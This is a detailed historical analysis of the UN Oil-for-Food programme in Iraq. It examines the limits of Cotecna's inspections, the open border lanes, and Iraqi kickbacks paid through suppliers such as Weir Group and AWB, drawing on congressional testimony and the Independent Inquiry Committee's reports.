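In March 1999, about two months into the contract, customs officer Jonas Larsen visited to evaluate Cotecna's services and attend its monthly meeting with the UN humanitarian coordinator's office in Baghdad. The exhibits of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations include his mission report, which Cotecna marked confidential in a fax that month. They also include notes of a meeting on 23–25 March about the report and Cotecna's "concerns with level of inspections".

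Cotecna replied to OIP in April that its "staffing does not allow to fulfill our contractual responsibilities", and that it did not believe these had been comprehensively fulfilled in the past either. "The past" could mean Lloyd's tenure, Cotecna's own first weeks, or both.

When Senator Norm Coleman read this passage to Pruniaux in 2005, Pruniaux confirmed that the firm had raised the problem. He said the UN did not add staff during the first phase, and he seemed to describe later requests as a commercial move to get more money. He added that the opinion at the time was that Cotecna could manage with the staff in its contract. A firm paid by the man-day has a reason to report that it needs more people, so the letter does not prove that the posts were understaffed. But a new contractor also took a risk by admitting to its client in writing that it was failing to meet its obligations.

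Kulyk, testifying at the same hearing, thought the early trouble came from unclear expectations. In his view, Cotecna had approached the job as a commercial inspection, which involves much more checking, and it became clear over time that the UN wanted less. A team too small for a commercial inspection could be large enough for a lighter check, so by this account the UN resolved the shortage of inspectors mainly by accepting less checking.

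### Backlogs and missing cargo

Iraqi officials wanted more say over when the inspectors signed. In May 1999 the minister of trade came to the inspectors at Umm Qasr with more than twenty heavily armed guards. Pruniaux said the minister told them that Iraq would not let any ship unload until a laboratory in Baghdad had finished its analysis. The visit badly shook many of the inspectors, and the intimidation peaked in 2001. Pruniaux also said that inspectors did not feel particularly threatened before the war, which is hard to reconcile with this account.

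For a period in 2001, OIP told Cotecna not to authenticate goods until a carrier had removed them from the port. Pruniaux presented this as an example of Iraq's attempts to influence payment. Suppliers had previously been able to get confirmation while their goods were still in the port, but the new rule let the port authority delay payment by holding on to a container. The port soon became badly congested, and suppliers complained off the record that the authorities would not release containers without a fee. OIP and Cotecna discussed the problem, the practice stopped, and the congestion eased at once.

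Pruniaux was repeating complaints from suppliers he did not name, but the congestion cleared quickly, which supports him. The exhibits of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations also point to trouble at the port that year. The subcommittee lists a January 2001 e-mail about containers leaving the port without inspection, with a note that "SOMO" was intentionally creating delays. SOMO was Iraq's State Oil Marketing Organization, which sold the country's oil, and its connection to the containers is unclear. An April 2001 e-mail concerned a "greenlight to reduce backlog in Umm Qasr". These descriptions show that Cotecna and the UN were discussing uninspected containers and a backlog, but they do not establish how many containers left uninspected or whether the new rule was the cause.

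Ventham's account suggests that the timing of authentication remained an issue. In early 2003 it appeared to him that authentication happened only after goods had left the wharf. He was not on the data team and may have misunderstood, or the goods may have moved only to storage elsewhere in the port.

Inspectors also lost track of cargo. Twice in about six weeks, Ventham's team could not find consignments that Iraqi port workers had unloaded between shifts. He reported both cases to his team leader and never learned what happened next. The problem had come up before, in a March 2000 e-mail about "authentications of missing cargos" that is among the subcommittee's exhibits.

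A supplier could still be paid for goods that had gone on to a ministry without inspection. According to Pruniaux, the supplier could bring the goods back to the entry point, Cotecna could send inspectors to wherever they were, or OIP could ask the ministry to confirm receipt. If the documents were convincing enough, OIP could let Cotecna authenticate without seeing the goods. He said this last option applied mostly to imports on the eve of the 2003 war, and the 661 Committee approved it. The ministry's confirmation was a weak check because the Iraqi government was a party to the contract.

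Longer shifts might have prevented some of these losses. Pruniaux said Umm Qasr operated around the clock, but Ventham's roster had two port shifts, 8 a.m. to 2 p.m. and 2 p.m. to 8 p.m. UN auditors had earlier faulted Cotecna over a 24-hour duty requirement. In a reply that The Washington Times (2005) published, the firm said it had merely adjusted shifts at certain sites to match the border's opening hours, and that inspectors kept working on authentications until at least midnight because of the time difference with New York. This defence is reasonable for a road crossing that closes at night, but weaker for a port where workers went on unloading ships after the inspectors had left the quay.

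### Cotecna and its former inspector

Pruniaux and Massey told senators that Cotecna had met its obligations in full, and Pruniaux said it had exceeded them. Ventham told the same hearing that Cotecna's inspections were inadequate. He had spent about eighteen years in the Australian customs service, so he knew what a thorough inspection involved. But he served at Umm Qasr only from 31 January to 17 March 2003, just before the war, and could not say how the port had operated in earlier years.

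In his written submission, Ventham said he received no training at his first post, Ar'ar, and that many inspectors knew little about customs work. He wrote that the team leader at Umm Qasr and his compatriots spent most of the day drinking vodka in their rooms. He recalled that when he resigned, Cotecna's contract manager told him the firm did not really want people with customs management experience, and that its other customs-trained inspectors did not question what it was doing. Kulyk, by contrast, praised Cotecna for hiring more inspectors with customs knowledge when OIP asked. Kulyk had left OIP in 2001, before Ventham arrived, and Cotecna was paying his salary when he testified.

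Massey called Ventham a disgruntled former employee who had quit after a demotion and the refusal of a pay rise, and called his testimony absurd and unsubstantiated. Ventham also regarded his last transfer as a demotion, but said it came shortly after he had reported his team's worries about safety and insurance in Iraq. The exhibits of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations include a letter of recommendation that Cotecna wrote for him on 24 September 2003, about a week before he left. His grievance is a reason to doubt his judgements of colleagues, but less reason to doubt his descriptions of how the teams chose containers or collected dockets, which are specific and don't make him look particularly good.

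The two sides were closer on the inspections themselves. Ventham conceded that the work he found inadequate was appropriate under OIP's instructions, and Cotecna said repeatedly that its role was limited and technical. They disagreed about whether such a limited check was worth having, which was a question more for the UN than for the firm.

### Inspection away from the port

Most of the inspectors left Umm Qasr on 17 March 2003, just before the invasion of Iraq. After a bomb destroyed the UN's Baghdad headquarters in August, the UN would not let Cotecna's staff return to the country. According to the guide printed by the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations, from October containers for Umm Qasr stopped first at ports in the United Arab Emirates, where Cotecna inspected them. Ships carrying bulk food went to a meeting point five to seven miles off Dubai, where inspectors went out in hired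 launches, boarded the ships and took samples.

An inspection near Dubai could not show that goods had reached Iraq, so Cotecna waited to authenticate the containers until the Coalition Provisional Authority, the occupation government, confirmed their arrival at Umm Qasr. Because one party now examined the goods and another reported their arrival, somebody had to make sure that both meant the same container.

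## Trucks at the land crossings

Inspectors at the port of Umm Qasr could compare each ship's cargo manifest with their own list. At the land crossings, trucks arrived separately, and the inspectors learned what a truck was carrying only if the driver brought them his papers. Ventham, the former Australian customs officer, worked at three of the four land posts between December 2002 and September 2003. He told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that in about a week at Al-Walid, on the road from Syria, he saw 400 or 500 trucks enter Iraq and inspected three.

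### Two lanes into Iraq

In response, Cotecna put forward its contract manager, Milan Radenovic, who had worked in Iraq for Lloyd's Register and then led Cotecna's team at Trebil, on the road from Jordan. He told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that each land crossing had two streams of traffic. One, which he described as normal traffic, went straight into Iraq in broad daylight. The other, made up of trucks carrying programme goods, turned off and parked at Cotecna's office. Drivers new to the route often missed the turn, and Iraqi customs officers sent them back.

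Ventham described a similar routine at Al-Walid, where inspectors would not deal with a driver until Iraqi customs had stamped his documents. Iraqi officials saw the trucks first, so the UN relied on the government under sanctions to help sort them. This barely weakened the check on programme goods, since suppliers had their own reasons to make their drivers stop. But Iraqi customs had no reason to send any other truck to the inspectors, who had no right to call it over.

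Evelyn Suarez, Cotecna's American lawyer, told the House Committee on International Relations that the firm could not stop any goods at the border or make a carrier present them for inspection. A supplier needed Cotecna's authentication to be paid from the escrow account, but a trader whose customer paid some other way lost nothing by driving past the inspectors.

Inspectors might not examine even the trucks that stopped voluntarily. In mid-January 2003 three trucks stopped at Ar'ar, near the Saudi border, with papers for goods outside the programme. The inspectors sent them to the Iraqi customs office, and Ventham watched them drive off towards Baghdad. He saw no programme goods during his five weeks or so at Ar'ar. The post had six inspectors and twelve local staff, and by his account the inspectors spent most of their time on the internet, watching DVDs, in the gym or in the bar.

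At the hearing of the House Committee on International Relations, Dana Rohrabacher raised an allegation of bribery, and later said that Iraqi and UN officials had described bribes to let certain materials through the border. Suarez replied that she had attended every interview of Cotecna employees and no investigator had raised the allegation. The open lane makes it harder to believe, because a smuggler who could use that lane for free had little reason to pay an inspector. A bribe would have made more sense for a supplier who wanted a false authentication.

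### What Ventham's count measures

Ventham's written submission describes about 200 trucks processed on their documents. The three trucks mentioned at the Senate hearing, out of 400 or 500, were therefore the ones he physically inspected, and the 200 were those whose drivers declared programme goods to him. At the hearing, it had sounded as though only those three carried programme goods.

His figures for total traffic also differ. He told the senators that he saw 400 or 500 trucks during the week, but wrote that 500 to 700 stood in the compound each day.

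| Post and period | Traffic Ventham reported | Trucks with programme goods |
|---|---|---|
| Al-Walid, January 2003 (spoken testimony) | 400–500 during the week | Total not given; he inspected three |
| Al-Walid, January 2003 (written submission) | 500–700 in the compound per day | About 200 processed by him, three of them inspected |
| Ar'ar, December 2002 to January 2003 | Three trucks | None |
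| Zakho, July to September 2003 | Often more than 200–300 in the compound | One or two |

If 400 to 500 trucks entered that week, the 200 he processed were 40 to 50 percent of them. If 500 to 700 different trucks came through on each of seven days, he processed only 4 to 6 percent. The real number of trucks was probably in between, because a driver with missing papers could wait up to a week, and a daily count would include his truck each day. Neither calculation includes trucks his colleagues handled, and he told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that other shifts might have processed trucks he did not see. Coverage at Al-Walid could therefore have been anything from about one truck in twenty to most of them.

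These are one man's estimates from one week, two months before a war, when traffic may have been unusual. Senator Norm Coleman added to the confusion when he introduced the subject with a photograph of a long line of trucks, which were tankers taking oil out of Iraq.

There is less evidence for Trebil. Radenovic gave no count, though he remembered so many oil tankers between Amman and the border that he worried about his inspectors having to overtake them. Cotecna and its critics agreed that the open lane existed, but it is unclear how much traffic used it and how much went through inspection. Rohrabacher told the House Committee on International Relations that witnesses had described two routes into Iraq, one through Cotecna and one with no inspection.

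The gap looks widest at Zakho, on the Turkish border, where Ventham supervised the post from July 2003. He once saw trucks queuing three and four abreast for 12 to 15 kilometres on the Turkish side, which would be roughly 1,800 to 3,000 vehicles at about 20 metres per truck. When he returned, the queue had shrunk, and his team told him they had processed two trucks, carrying portable school buildings. But the Security Council had lifted most trade sanctions in May, so traders could legally bring in most civilian goods outside the programme, and the Zakho figures are weak evidence about smuggling before the war.

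Inspectors could not have made up for low coverage by searching declared goods more thoroughly. Suppose 1,000 trucks cross in a week, 400 of them stop, and the inspectors open 40 of those, or 4 percent of the traffic. Opening all 400 would raise this to 40 percent, but a smuggler who doesn't stop would still face no risk of a search. More searching would have protected the escrow account against false deliveries but done little to enforce the sanctions.

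### What the other trucks carried

Ventham told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that the trucks he did not inspect carried wood, piping, machinery components and agricultural equipment. Some of this may have been programme goods that he or his colleagues processed on paper, some may have been "661 goods", which were also legal, and the rest could have been contraband. Nobody from the UN at the crossing had the job of telling them apart.

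Some of the traffic from Jordan came from a trade that the Security Council knew about and tolerated. Jordan bought Iraqi oil outside the programme, and the 661 Committee "took note" of this without approving or stopping it. Patrick Kennedy, a US ambassador to the UN, testified that the United States supported this response because Jordan was an important ally with no affordable alternative. In information added to the hearing record, he explained that Jordan's government was supposed to deposit payment for the oil in an account at the Central Bank of Jordan, and Jordanian companies were to be paid from that account for goods they exported to Iraqi ministries.

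A Jordanian company paid in this way did not need an inspector's signature at Trebil. If an Iraqi ministry bought from two Jordanian firms, one paid from the escrow account and the other from the account in Amman, only the first firm's truck would need to stop. Kennedy said Jordan had assured Washington that the trade would not help Iraq's weapons programmes, but Cotecna's inspectors had no authority to check this.

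The trade with Turkey was less formal. From 1996, Turkey asked the 661 Committee for permission to expand its oil trade with Iraq. Senator Carl Levin said the United States kept the Committee from considering the request instead of voting it down, so the trade continued. Kennedy said Washington had urged Turkey to barter for acceptable goods, but acknowledged that the US government knew about the sales. The hearing produced much more evidence about the oil leaving for Turkey than about the goods that came back. Kennedy also said the United States had not made the same allowance for Syria. The Syrian road led to Al-Walid, so the traffic that troubled Ventham most before the war had less political protection than the trade through Trebil.

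Levin estimated that Iraq earned about 73 percent of its illicit revenue from open oil sales to its neighbours. That money never entered the escrow account, so goods bought with it could cross the border without authentication.

How much of this was military equipment is disputed. Joseph Christoff of the US Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, confirmed the office's 2002 finding of no sign that Iraq was buying large weapons systems such as aircraft, ships or armour. Coleman replied that, as he recalled from a later report by the weapons inspector Charles Duelfer, the budget of Iraq's military industry body had grown from about $7.8 million a year to $500 million by 2003. Both could be true, since parts and tools are easier than tanks to hide among ordinary freight. The testimony does not trace particular military goods to particular trucks.

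There was also undeclared traffic at the port of Umm Qasr, where Ventham saw dhows, small tankers, ferries and landing barges moving freely up and down the strait, particularly at night. Colleagues told him that smuggling there was common knowledge and that Cotecna could inspect only the vessels that OIP reported to it. He added that he had not witnessed any smuggling himself.

### Who was supposed to police the traffic

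Kennedy told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that UN member states were responsible for keeping prohibited goods out of Iraq. Security Council resolutions bound every government, and each had to control its own companies and exports. The 661 Committee monitored compliance but could act only by consensus. The UN Secretariat, including OIP, had no authority to serve as a border patrol. If a government ignored its obligations, Kennedy said, the only penalty was world opinion, unless the Council passed another resolution.

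For the land crossings, this meant relying on Jordan, Syria, Turkey and Saudi Arabia to police trade that benefited their own economies. Turkey claimed that the Gulf War and the sanctions had cost it about $35 billion. Suarez told the House Committee on International Relations that nobody at the border enforced the sanctions and that Iraqi customs had no interest in doing so. This is compatible with Kennedy's account, because neighbouring governments had the legal duty to enforce the sanctions but nobody at the crossings checked whether they did.

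The UN had used a different arrangement in the Balkans, where Vernon Kulyk, the former OIP customs expert, had monitored sanctions in 1993 and 1994. Customs officers there watched all the goods crossing the border and reported anything that fell outside humanitarian relief. They gave the UN a picture of the whole flow of goods, which the inspectors in Iraq never did.

But better reporting alone would probably not have changed much. Kulyk said he had seen traffic outside the programme on his visits to Iraq, and that mission reports to the 661 Committee mentioned it. Saybolt, the firm that monitored Iraq's oil exports, told the UN in March 2001 about oil smuggling into Turkey, and its lawyer knew of no action that followed. The lawyer had an interest in showing that Saybolt had spoken up, but there is other evidence that reporting had little effect. Representative Adam Schiff told the House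 Committee on International Relations that fourteen supertankers loaded nearly seven million barrels of smuggled oil at an Iraqi port in February 2003. Saybolt e-mailed the multinational naval force and named one of the ships. The force acknowledged the message but let the tankers go, in Schiff's view because the oil was bound for Jordan.

Cotecna maintained that none of this was its job. Robert Massey, its chief executive, testified that the firm was not contracted to intercept prohibited goods or to do anything with goods that carriers did not voluntarily present. Suarez conceded that the contract was vague, but Kennedy, who had no stake in the company, described its role the same way. Ventham agreed that these were the inspectors' instructions, though he thought the inspectors could have been more proactive in assessing what came into Iraq.

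Cotecna's defence is convincing on enforcement, because a private firm could not have given itself the power to search trucks on Iraqi territory. Counting the trucks would have been much easier, since the inspectors were already beside the road. But Radenovic said they had no duty to report on other traffic, and that any interest they took in it was personal. If OIP had asked for a daily tally of the trucks in each lane, the 661 Committee could have known roughly what share of the traffic its inspectors checked, though the Iraqis might have objected to the count.

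### The move out of Iraq in 2003

After their evacuation on 17 March 2003, most of the Umm Qasr team gathered in Amman and did very little for about three weeks. The Lloyd's inspectors had returned to their old posts after withdrawing in 1998, but this time Cotecna set up new posts outside Iraq. Ventham flew to Turkey on 7 April with 28 colleagues to open an office in the port of Iskenderun. Other teams were to work from Aqaba in Jordan, Latakia in Syria, Dubai and Kuwait City.

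These offices were mostly far from Iraq, and their inspectors could examine only cargo that OIP had notified to them, even when shipping companies asked them to look at more. Ventham thought his team did more physical inspections in Turkey, mainly at the port of Mersin, than at his earlier posts, but he recalled none of wheat. OIP told the team that a World Food Programme representative would inspect the wheat, and the team authenticated the shipments on his word or OIP's. The team also authenticated many UN agencies' goods without inspection. Ventham considered that reasonable at the time, and a false signature on those goods would have done less harm because it would not have released payment.

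Inspectors went back to Zakho in July, but the UN pulled them out of Iraq again after the bombing of its Baghdad headquarters in August. In October the UN Office of the Iraq Programme announced in its *Notices for Companies and Delegations* that the inspectors would work in customs yards just across the border.

| Iraqi entry point | Inspection site |
|---|---|
| Trebil | Al Karama, Jordan |
| Al-Walid | At Tanf, Syria |
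| Zakho | Silopi, Turkey |

The UN dropped Ar'ar as an entry point and told suppliers to amend any contract that named it. The new arrangement took full effect on 10 October and was due to last until 21 November 2003, when the UN's part in the programme ended.

### Proving arrival from another country

Before the war, an inspector who saw a truck at Trebil also knew that it was in Iraq. Al Karama was in Jordan, near the border, so a driver inspected there still had to cross and could in principle turn back or sell the load. Ventham estimated that Silopi was 12 to 15 kilometres from the crossing, which left some room for this. The risk was probably small for a truck about to leave through a customs post, but the inspector's signature did not prove that the truck had entered Iraq.

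The UN recognised this problem for containers inspected in the Gulf, which Cotecna could authenticate only after hearing that they had reached Umm Qasr. The notice set out no second confirmation for trucks and only told suppliers to carry the goods on to their destinations after inspection. By the UN's reasoning, a truck inspected at Al Karama had not arrived in Iraq either. Matching each inspection to an Iraqi customs record of entry would have confirmed that the goods had entered Iraq, but would again have meant relying on officials inside the country.

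After Gulf containers were inspected in Dubai or Jebel Ali, Cotecna sealed any that were not already sealed, and smaller ships took the containers to Umm Qasr. The port authority there told Cotecna when a container had come ashore with its seal intact. An intact seal is good evidence that nobody has opened the doors since the container was sealed. But if a container reached Dubai already sealed and the inspectors left it that way, the seal could not show that they had seen what was inside.

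The port authority also confirmed that bulk cargo inspected in the waters off Dubai had arrived and been unloaded. The notice did not require seals on the holds, so the UN relied on the port authority's word that the cargo unloaded was the cargo Cotecna had sampled, in the same quantity.

Some suppliers also wanted payment for goods they said had entered Iraq before these rules took effect. The UN Office of the Iraq Programme asked them to e-mail scanned documents and said it would seek confirmation from officials in Iraq.

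Ventham had investigated a similar claim at Zakho that summer. A Turkish company said it had delivered equipment worth more than $2.5 million to a power plant near Baghdad during the war, but it had no Cotecna stamp. The company gave Ventham photocopies on which the customs stamps were blurred and the recipient's name was unreadable. The copy of the driver's passport showed no border stamps, and the company could not produce the driver. Neither Turkish nor Iraqi customs had any record of the truck crossing. The war might explain why Iraq had no record, but it is a weaker explanation for Turkey.

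The supplier came to Zakho and pleaded with Ventham to sign. Ventham wrote that he also received instructions to disregard his findings, and still refused to sign. He later heard that the UN had paid the company after it appealed through its country's UN representative, but he could not confirm this.

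## Overpriced and substandard goods that passed as authentic

Ventham refused to sign for the power-plant equipment because nobody could show that it had reached Iraq. But the Iraqi government made far more money from goods that did arrive, in the right quantity and with valid papers, because their prices included secret payments to it. According to the Independent Inquiry Committee's *Manipulation of the Oil-for-Food Programme by the Iraqi Regime* (2005), these kickbacks exceeded $1.5 billion and involved the contracts of 2,253 companies.

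Iraq overpaid for imports to get cash it could control. Its oil money sat in the escrow account, and it could use that money to buy goods but could not withdraw it. If a ministry agreed to pay $110 for something worth $100, and the supplier quietly returned $10, the government had turned $10 under UN control into money it could spend as it liked.

### How Iraq collected

The kickbacks began in mid-1999, when Iraq started charging suppliers who shipped through Umm Qasr far more for "inland transportation" than the trucking cost. In August 2000 Vice President Taha Yassin Ramadan told all ministries to add an "after-sales-service" fee of 2 to 5 percent on food and medicine and 5 to 10 percent on everything else. In October the leadership raised the minimum to 10 percent, which became the standard rate, though some suppliers paid up to 30 percent. By March 2003 the service fees had brought in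 about $1.02 billion and the transport fees about $0.53 billion.

Iraq enforced payment of kickbacks at the same border crossings where the UN's inspectors worked. Banks in Jordan and Lebanon sent the Central Bank of Iraq daily notices listing the suppliers that had paid and their contract numbers, and the central bank told the ministries. Officials normally refused to let goods unload until the money had arrived, although they allowed some trusted suppliers to pay later. Shipping agents told the Independent Inquiry Committee that they routinely confirmed payment before carrying a cargo to Iraq, and none knew of goods getting in on later contracts without it. The payment check seems to have been harder to avoid than the UN inspection.

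### A contract for pump parts

Weir Group, an engineering company based in Glasgow, sold pumps and spare parts to Iraq mainly through a French subsidiary, WEMCO Envirotech. The Independent Inquiry Committee obtained four side agreements in which a Weir employee promised payments to Iraq. In the largest, dated 31 January 2001, he promised €461,910 on a contract for oil pumping parts. The contract that went to the UN, dated 22 April 2001 and worth about €5 million, did not mention the promise, though it carried what appeared to be the same signature and company stamp.

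The committee's account omits the price without the kickback, but that price can be estimated by assuming Iraq applied its standard 10 percent.

| Part of the price | Amount |
|---|---|
| Price without the kickback | €4,619,100 |
| 10 percent added for Iraq | €461,910 |
| Price submitted to the UN | €5,081,010 |

The total fits the contract's stated value. Weir would apparently have accepted the first figure for the parts, though other customers may have paid less.

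Weir's agent in Baghdad told investigators that he handled the payments. He offered to advance the money himself, and arranged for Weir's payments to go through Corsin Financial, a Swiss company, to his account in Jordan and then to the Iraqi state bank Rafidain. A summary kept by Iraq's Ministry of Oil shows that €461,906 reached an Iraqi-controlled account at Rafidain's Amman branch on 18 February 2002, four euros less than promised. In January 2002, the subsidiary's financial manager warned in an e-mail about other contracts that the shipping company needed proof that Weir had paid the "10% after sales tax" before Iraq would let the ship unload.

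The committee published no arrival record for these parts, so the remaining steps are inferred from the programme's rules. If the parts matched the approved contract, an inspector at the border would have correctly authenticated them, and the bank would have paid Weir's subsidiary the full €5.08 million from the escrow account. The subsidiary would have kept €4.62 million, before the agent's commission, and Iraq's government would have received the rest.

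Weir at first blamed the agent, saying he had assured the company that the money would not go to the Iraqi regime. The employee who signed the side agreements told investigators by telephone, "I work for the company and I did as I was told." The company later pleaded guilty. According to Scotland's prosecution service, COPFS, Weir paid more than £3 million in kickbacks through a Swiss account between September 2001 and April 2004, and more than £1.4 million to its agent. In December 2010 the High Court in Edinburgh fined Weir £3 million and confiscated £13.9 million, which BBC News' *Weir Group fined £3m over Saddam sanctions breaches* describes as illegal profits.

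### Why the inspector could not see it

Inspectors checked the goods against a contract whose price already included the kickback. They probably had each item's unit value in their database, but a pump part looks the same whether it costs €100 or €110. Opening every crate would not have revealed the kickback, because the side agreement was in the files of the supplier and the ministry, and the money moved through Switzerland and Jordan.

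Prices for services were even easier to inflate. An Iraqi official told the Independent Inquiry Committee that a ministry could describe a three-stage repair project as a more expensive four-stage one without UN inspectors or contract reviewers noticing. An inspector visiting the site might confirm that the repaired machine worked but would struggle to tell how many stages the repair had needed.

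The committee reported no systematic failure by Lloyd's or Cotecna to perform their contracts, but it had concentrated on allegations of corruption and had not fully reviewed their work. The finding is consistent with the $1.5 billion in kickbacks, because the UN had hired neither firm to judge prices.

### A shipload of wheat

The payments in a corrupt sale are better documented for the *Bei Hai*, a ship that carried 41,759 tonnes of Australian wheat to Umm Qasr in 2002. The escrow account paid the supplier, Australia's main wheat exporter AWB, €11.09 million for the cargo. AWB paid €2.33 million, or 21 percent of that, to a Jordanian company called Alia for "inland transportation", which left AWB with about €210 of the €266 price per tonne. The bank could not pay without the UN's confirmation of arrival, so an inspector almost certainly authenticated this wheat.

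Iraq's Ministry of Transportation partly owned Alia, which did no trucking. Alia kept a commission of 0.25 percent and passed the rest to an Iraqi state shipping company. An Iraqi record from June 2002 assigns about two-thirds of the money to the Finance Ministry and smaller amounts to bodies that moved or unloaded the grain. Some of the fee may therefore have covered real work, though Alia's general manager told the Independent Inquiry Committee that there were no costs beyond perhaps $10 for the driver.

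AWB paid more than $221 million in such fees over the programme, equal to about 14 percent of all the kickbacks. It said it had believed Alia was a real trucking company. The committee could not prove otherwise, but found many warning signs, including a fax saying that the Iraqi shipping company would hold a vessel in port until it received its money. AWB said it had not contested sharp increases in the fee because they were "revenue neutral", meaning it could add them to the price and recover them from the escrow account.

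Alia also supplied Toyota vehicles to Iraq. It said that on one contract it had raised the price by more than $4,000 per vehicle at the government's request, then used the extra money to buy fifty more vehicles, which it shipped to Iraq without inspection. Inspectors could have correctly authenticated every declared vehicle without seeing the fifty that made up the kickback.

### Price review in New York

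OIP's customs experts were supposed to catch inflated prices before a contract reached the 661 Committee. Their workload grew from several hundred contracts in the programme's first six-month phase to nearly 4,000 in its seventh. The number of separate items they had to price rose from 8,571 to a peak of 184,647 in the eighth phase, which began in June 2000, just before Iraq introduced its service fee.

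The Independent Inquiry Committee found that the experts had neither the training nor the tools to check prices. A UN auditor noted in 1997 that they did not receive the commodity price bulletins that the UN's oil overseers used. By 2000 they were comparing prices with those in earlier applications and searching the internet. Earlier applications were a poor guide once kickbacks became universal, because a price inflated by 10 percent looked normal beside others inflated by the same amount.

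When a price looked odd, the experts asked the supplier to explain it. Felicity Johnston, OIP's chief customs expert from 1999, said they accepted explanations that sounded credible, such as a rise in steel prices, without checking them. She added that her office had to balance enforcing the sanctions against getting supplies to Iraq quickly, and that OIP discouraged speculation about wrongdoing without specific evidence.

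After newspapers reported the kickbacks in March 2001, Sevan asked for a review of OIP's procedures. Farid Zarif, who ran contract processing, replied that the customs experts "are not actually experts in international commodities markets". Sevan suggested hiring one or two people who were, which the programme could afford, since its administrative account had a surplus of $229 million at the end of 1999. Instead, OIP asked an expert on goods with military uses who already worked there to build a price database. The Volcker committee found no sign that the database helped detect the kickbacks.

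The experts were also unsure what they could do about a price they thought too high, and OIP had no clear rule for separating absurd prices from merely high ones. Johnston believed that OIP could ask questions and leave a contract inactive if no answer came, but could not reject it outright. She was annoyed when Britain suggested in April 2001 that OIP could have declined to circulate some suspicious contracts. Darko Mocibob, an OIP programme officer, agreed with Johnston about OIP's authority, but when investigators asked him about a contract for 100 pencils at $10,000, he conceded that a customs expert could have turned it down.

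Vernon Kulyk, a former deputy chief customs expert, has said that OIP reported suspected overpricing to the 661 Committee. The Independent Inquiry Committee partly supports him. Mocibob recalled that OIP had sent the 661 Committee about seventy contracts with notes about high prices. But Iraq signed more than 10,000 contracts from the eighth phase onward, and nearly all of them included a kickback. Even if all seventy came from that group, OIP flagged fewer than one in a hundred of the contracts with kickbacks. Its notes usually said only that a price seemed high or was higher than before, which gave the diplomats on the 661 Committee little to act on.

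Some of the overpricing should have been fairly easy to spot. AWB signed a wheat contract at $175 a tonne in July 2000 and another at about $215 in November. Over those four months its average payment to Alia rose from about $14 to $45 a tonne, which accounts for most of the price increase. The customs experts did not know about the payments, but wheat has a published world price, and a grain specialist could have asked why Iraq's price had jumped by 23 percent. AWB's first contracts under the transport scheme disclosed "discharge costs" of up to $12 a tonne, but its later contracts did not state the amount, which was growing.

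American defence auditors who reviewed 759 contracts in 2003 found possible overpricing in about half of them, totalling $656 million. That total is uncertain because the auditors were looking for contracts to renegotiate and had to estimate fair prices. Food was the worst category, with nearly nine in ten contracts potentially overpriced, by an average of 22 percent, which is striking because staple foods are among the easiest goods to price. The Independent Inquiry Committee compared prices in more than 1,600 contracts with market data and also found that Iraq paid well above market prices, by more than the kickbacks seemed to explain. Suppliers may have charged extra for the risk of trading with Iraq, and Iraq may have rewarded companies from friendly countries.

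Cotecna says it offered the UN price-related services after 1998 and that the UN declined. The firm had an interest in saying so once the kickbacks were public, but the claim is plausible, since price verification had been part of the job it won in 1992. Such a service would probably have caught overpriced wheat, sugar or rice. Overpriced custom-made pump parts would have been harder to catch, because the price an honest supplier might charge for a special order could easily vary by 10 percent. The firm would also have needed someone in New York willing to stop a contract when it reported an inflated price.

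### Food that was fit to eat

Inspectors had food samples tested for fitness for human consumption. They did not test whether the food was the grade the ministry had bought, so a supplier could deliver a cheaper grade and still pass.

Suppose a ministry orders 10,000 tonnes of rice at $300 a tonne, with no more than 5 percent broken grains. The supplier sends rice with 25 percent broken grains, worth, say, $260 a tonne. The rice is clean and safe, so it passes a laboratory test for mould, insects and contamination. The weight is right, and the papers describe the rice in the contract. The supplier receives $3 million for rice worth $2.6 million and keeps the $400,000 difference.

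That would more than cover a 10 percent kickback of $300,000. The fraud would also get past the price review in New York, because $300 might be a fair price for the rice named in the contract. Only someone who compared the grain itself with the specification would notice it.

The Independent Inquiry Committee recognised that suppliers could have paid kickbacks this way. Two former officials of an Iraqi state company said that some suppliers deliberately sent poor goods to raise their profits and could be persuaded to share the gain with the regime. Another Iraqi official denied that any such scheme existed, and Ramadan denied that Iraq had a policy of buying poor goods. US Senate investigators put Iraq's illicit income from substandard goods at $2.1 billion, but the Committee said it had too little evidence to make an estimate.

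Poor goods did arrive, and former Iraqi officials gave examples that included wheat, medicine, animal feed, vehicles, generators and batteries. Iraq was partly to blame, because it favoured suppliers from friendly countries and kept buying from some that had already sent bad shipments. A former transport minister said his ministry sometimes had to take Russian cars instead of German ones. But if the contract was for Russian cars and the cars matched it, an inspector was right to authenticate them.

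A confidential witness made a more damaging allegation, telling the committee that companies routinely substituted lower-quality goods for those in their contracts. The witness said the shipping papers often described different goods from the contract, yet the shipments still cleared inspection. If so, inspectors were failing at the comparison they had been hired to make. The committee gave no examples that would show how common this was.

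### The 1999 dispute over quality and liability

Cotecna and OIP argued about these limits from the firm's first weeks. Exhibits published by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations include Cotecna faxes from February 1999 about laboratory analysis and the phrase "fit for human consumption". In March the firm wrote to OIP and to its own team at Umm Qasr about claims from Iraqi receivers. In late April, most of the correspondence between Cotecna and OIP was still about quality, quantity and liability.

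Liability mattered because a ministry that received bad flour might try to hold Cotecna responsible if it read the firm's signature as certifying quality. If the signature confirmed only that the goods had arrived and matched the papers, the ministry had a claim against the supplier. The UN paid Cotecna for inspectors' time, whatever the value of the cargo, so a single claim could have cost the firm far more than it earned from checking the shipment. Miscounting a delivery carried the same risk.

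In May Sevan wrote to Iraq's UN mission about quality inspection, and OIP faxed Cotecna about his letter. Cotecna also circulated a fax that month on the sampling methods its sites used. In July Sevan told the Security Council that goods arriving defective or substandard had become "a major problem" for Iraq. OIP responded by leaving quality to the ministries and their own commercial inspectors.

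### Medicines

A tablet can carry the right name and expiry date but contain too little of the active ingredient. Detecting this takes a chemical test, which the memorandum with Iraq allowed inspectors to order when necessary. Two Cotecna e-mails among the exhibits of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations suggest that inspectors generally did not order these tests in early 1999. The subcommittee describes the first e-mail, from April, as being about medical samples that were waiting, with the note "procedures--no testing". The second, from June, was about new medical samples and "concerns with quality".

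Inspectors were therefore collecting samples of medicine that spring, but apparently had no procedure for testing them. The June e-mail shows that someone was worried about quality, but not that testing followed. Authentication of medicines in this period seems to have relied on the documents, the count and whatever an inspector could see on the packaging, so a hospital could not safely treat it as proof that the drugs would work.

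### Why Iraq could not inspect first

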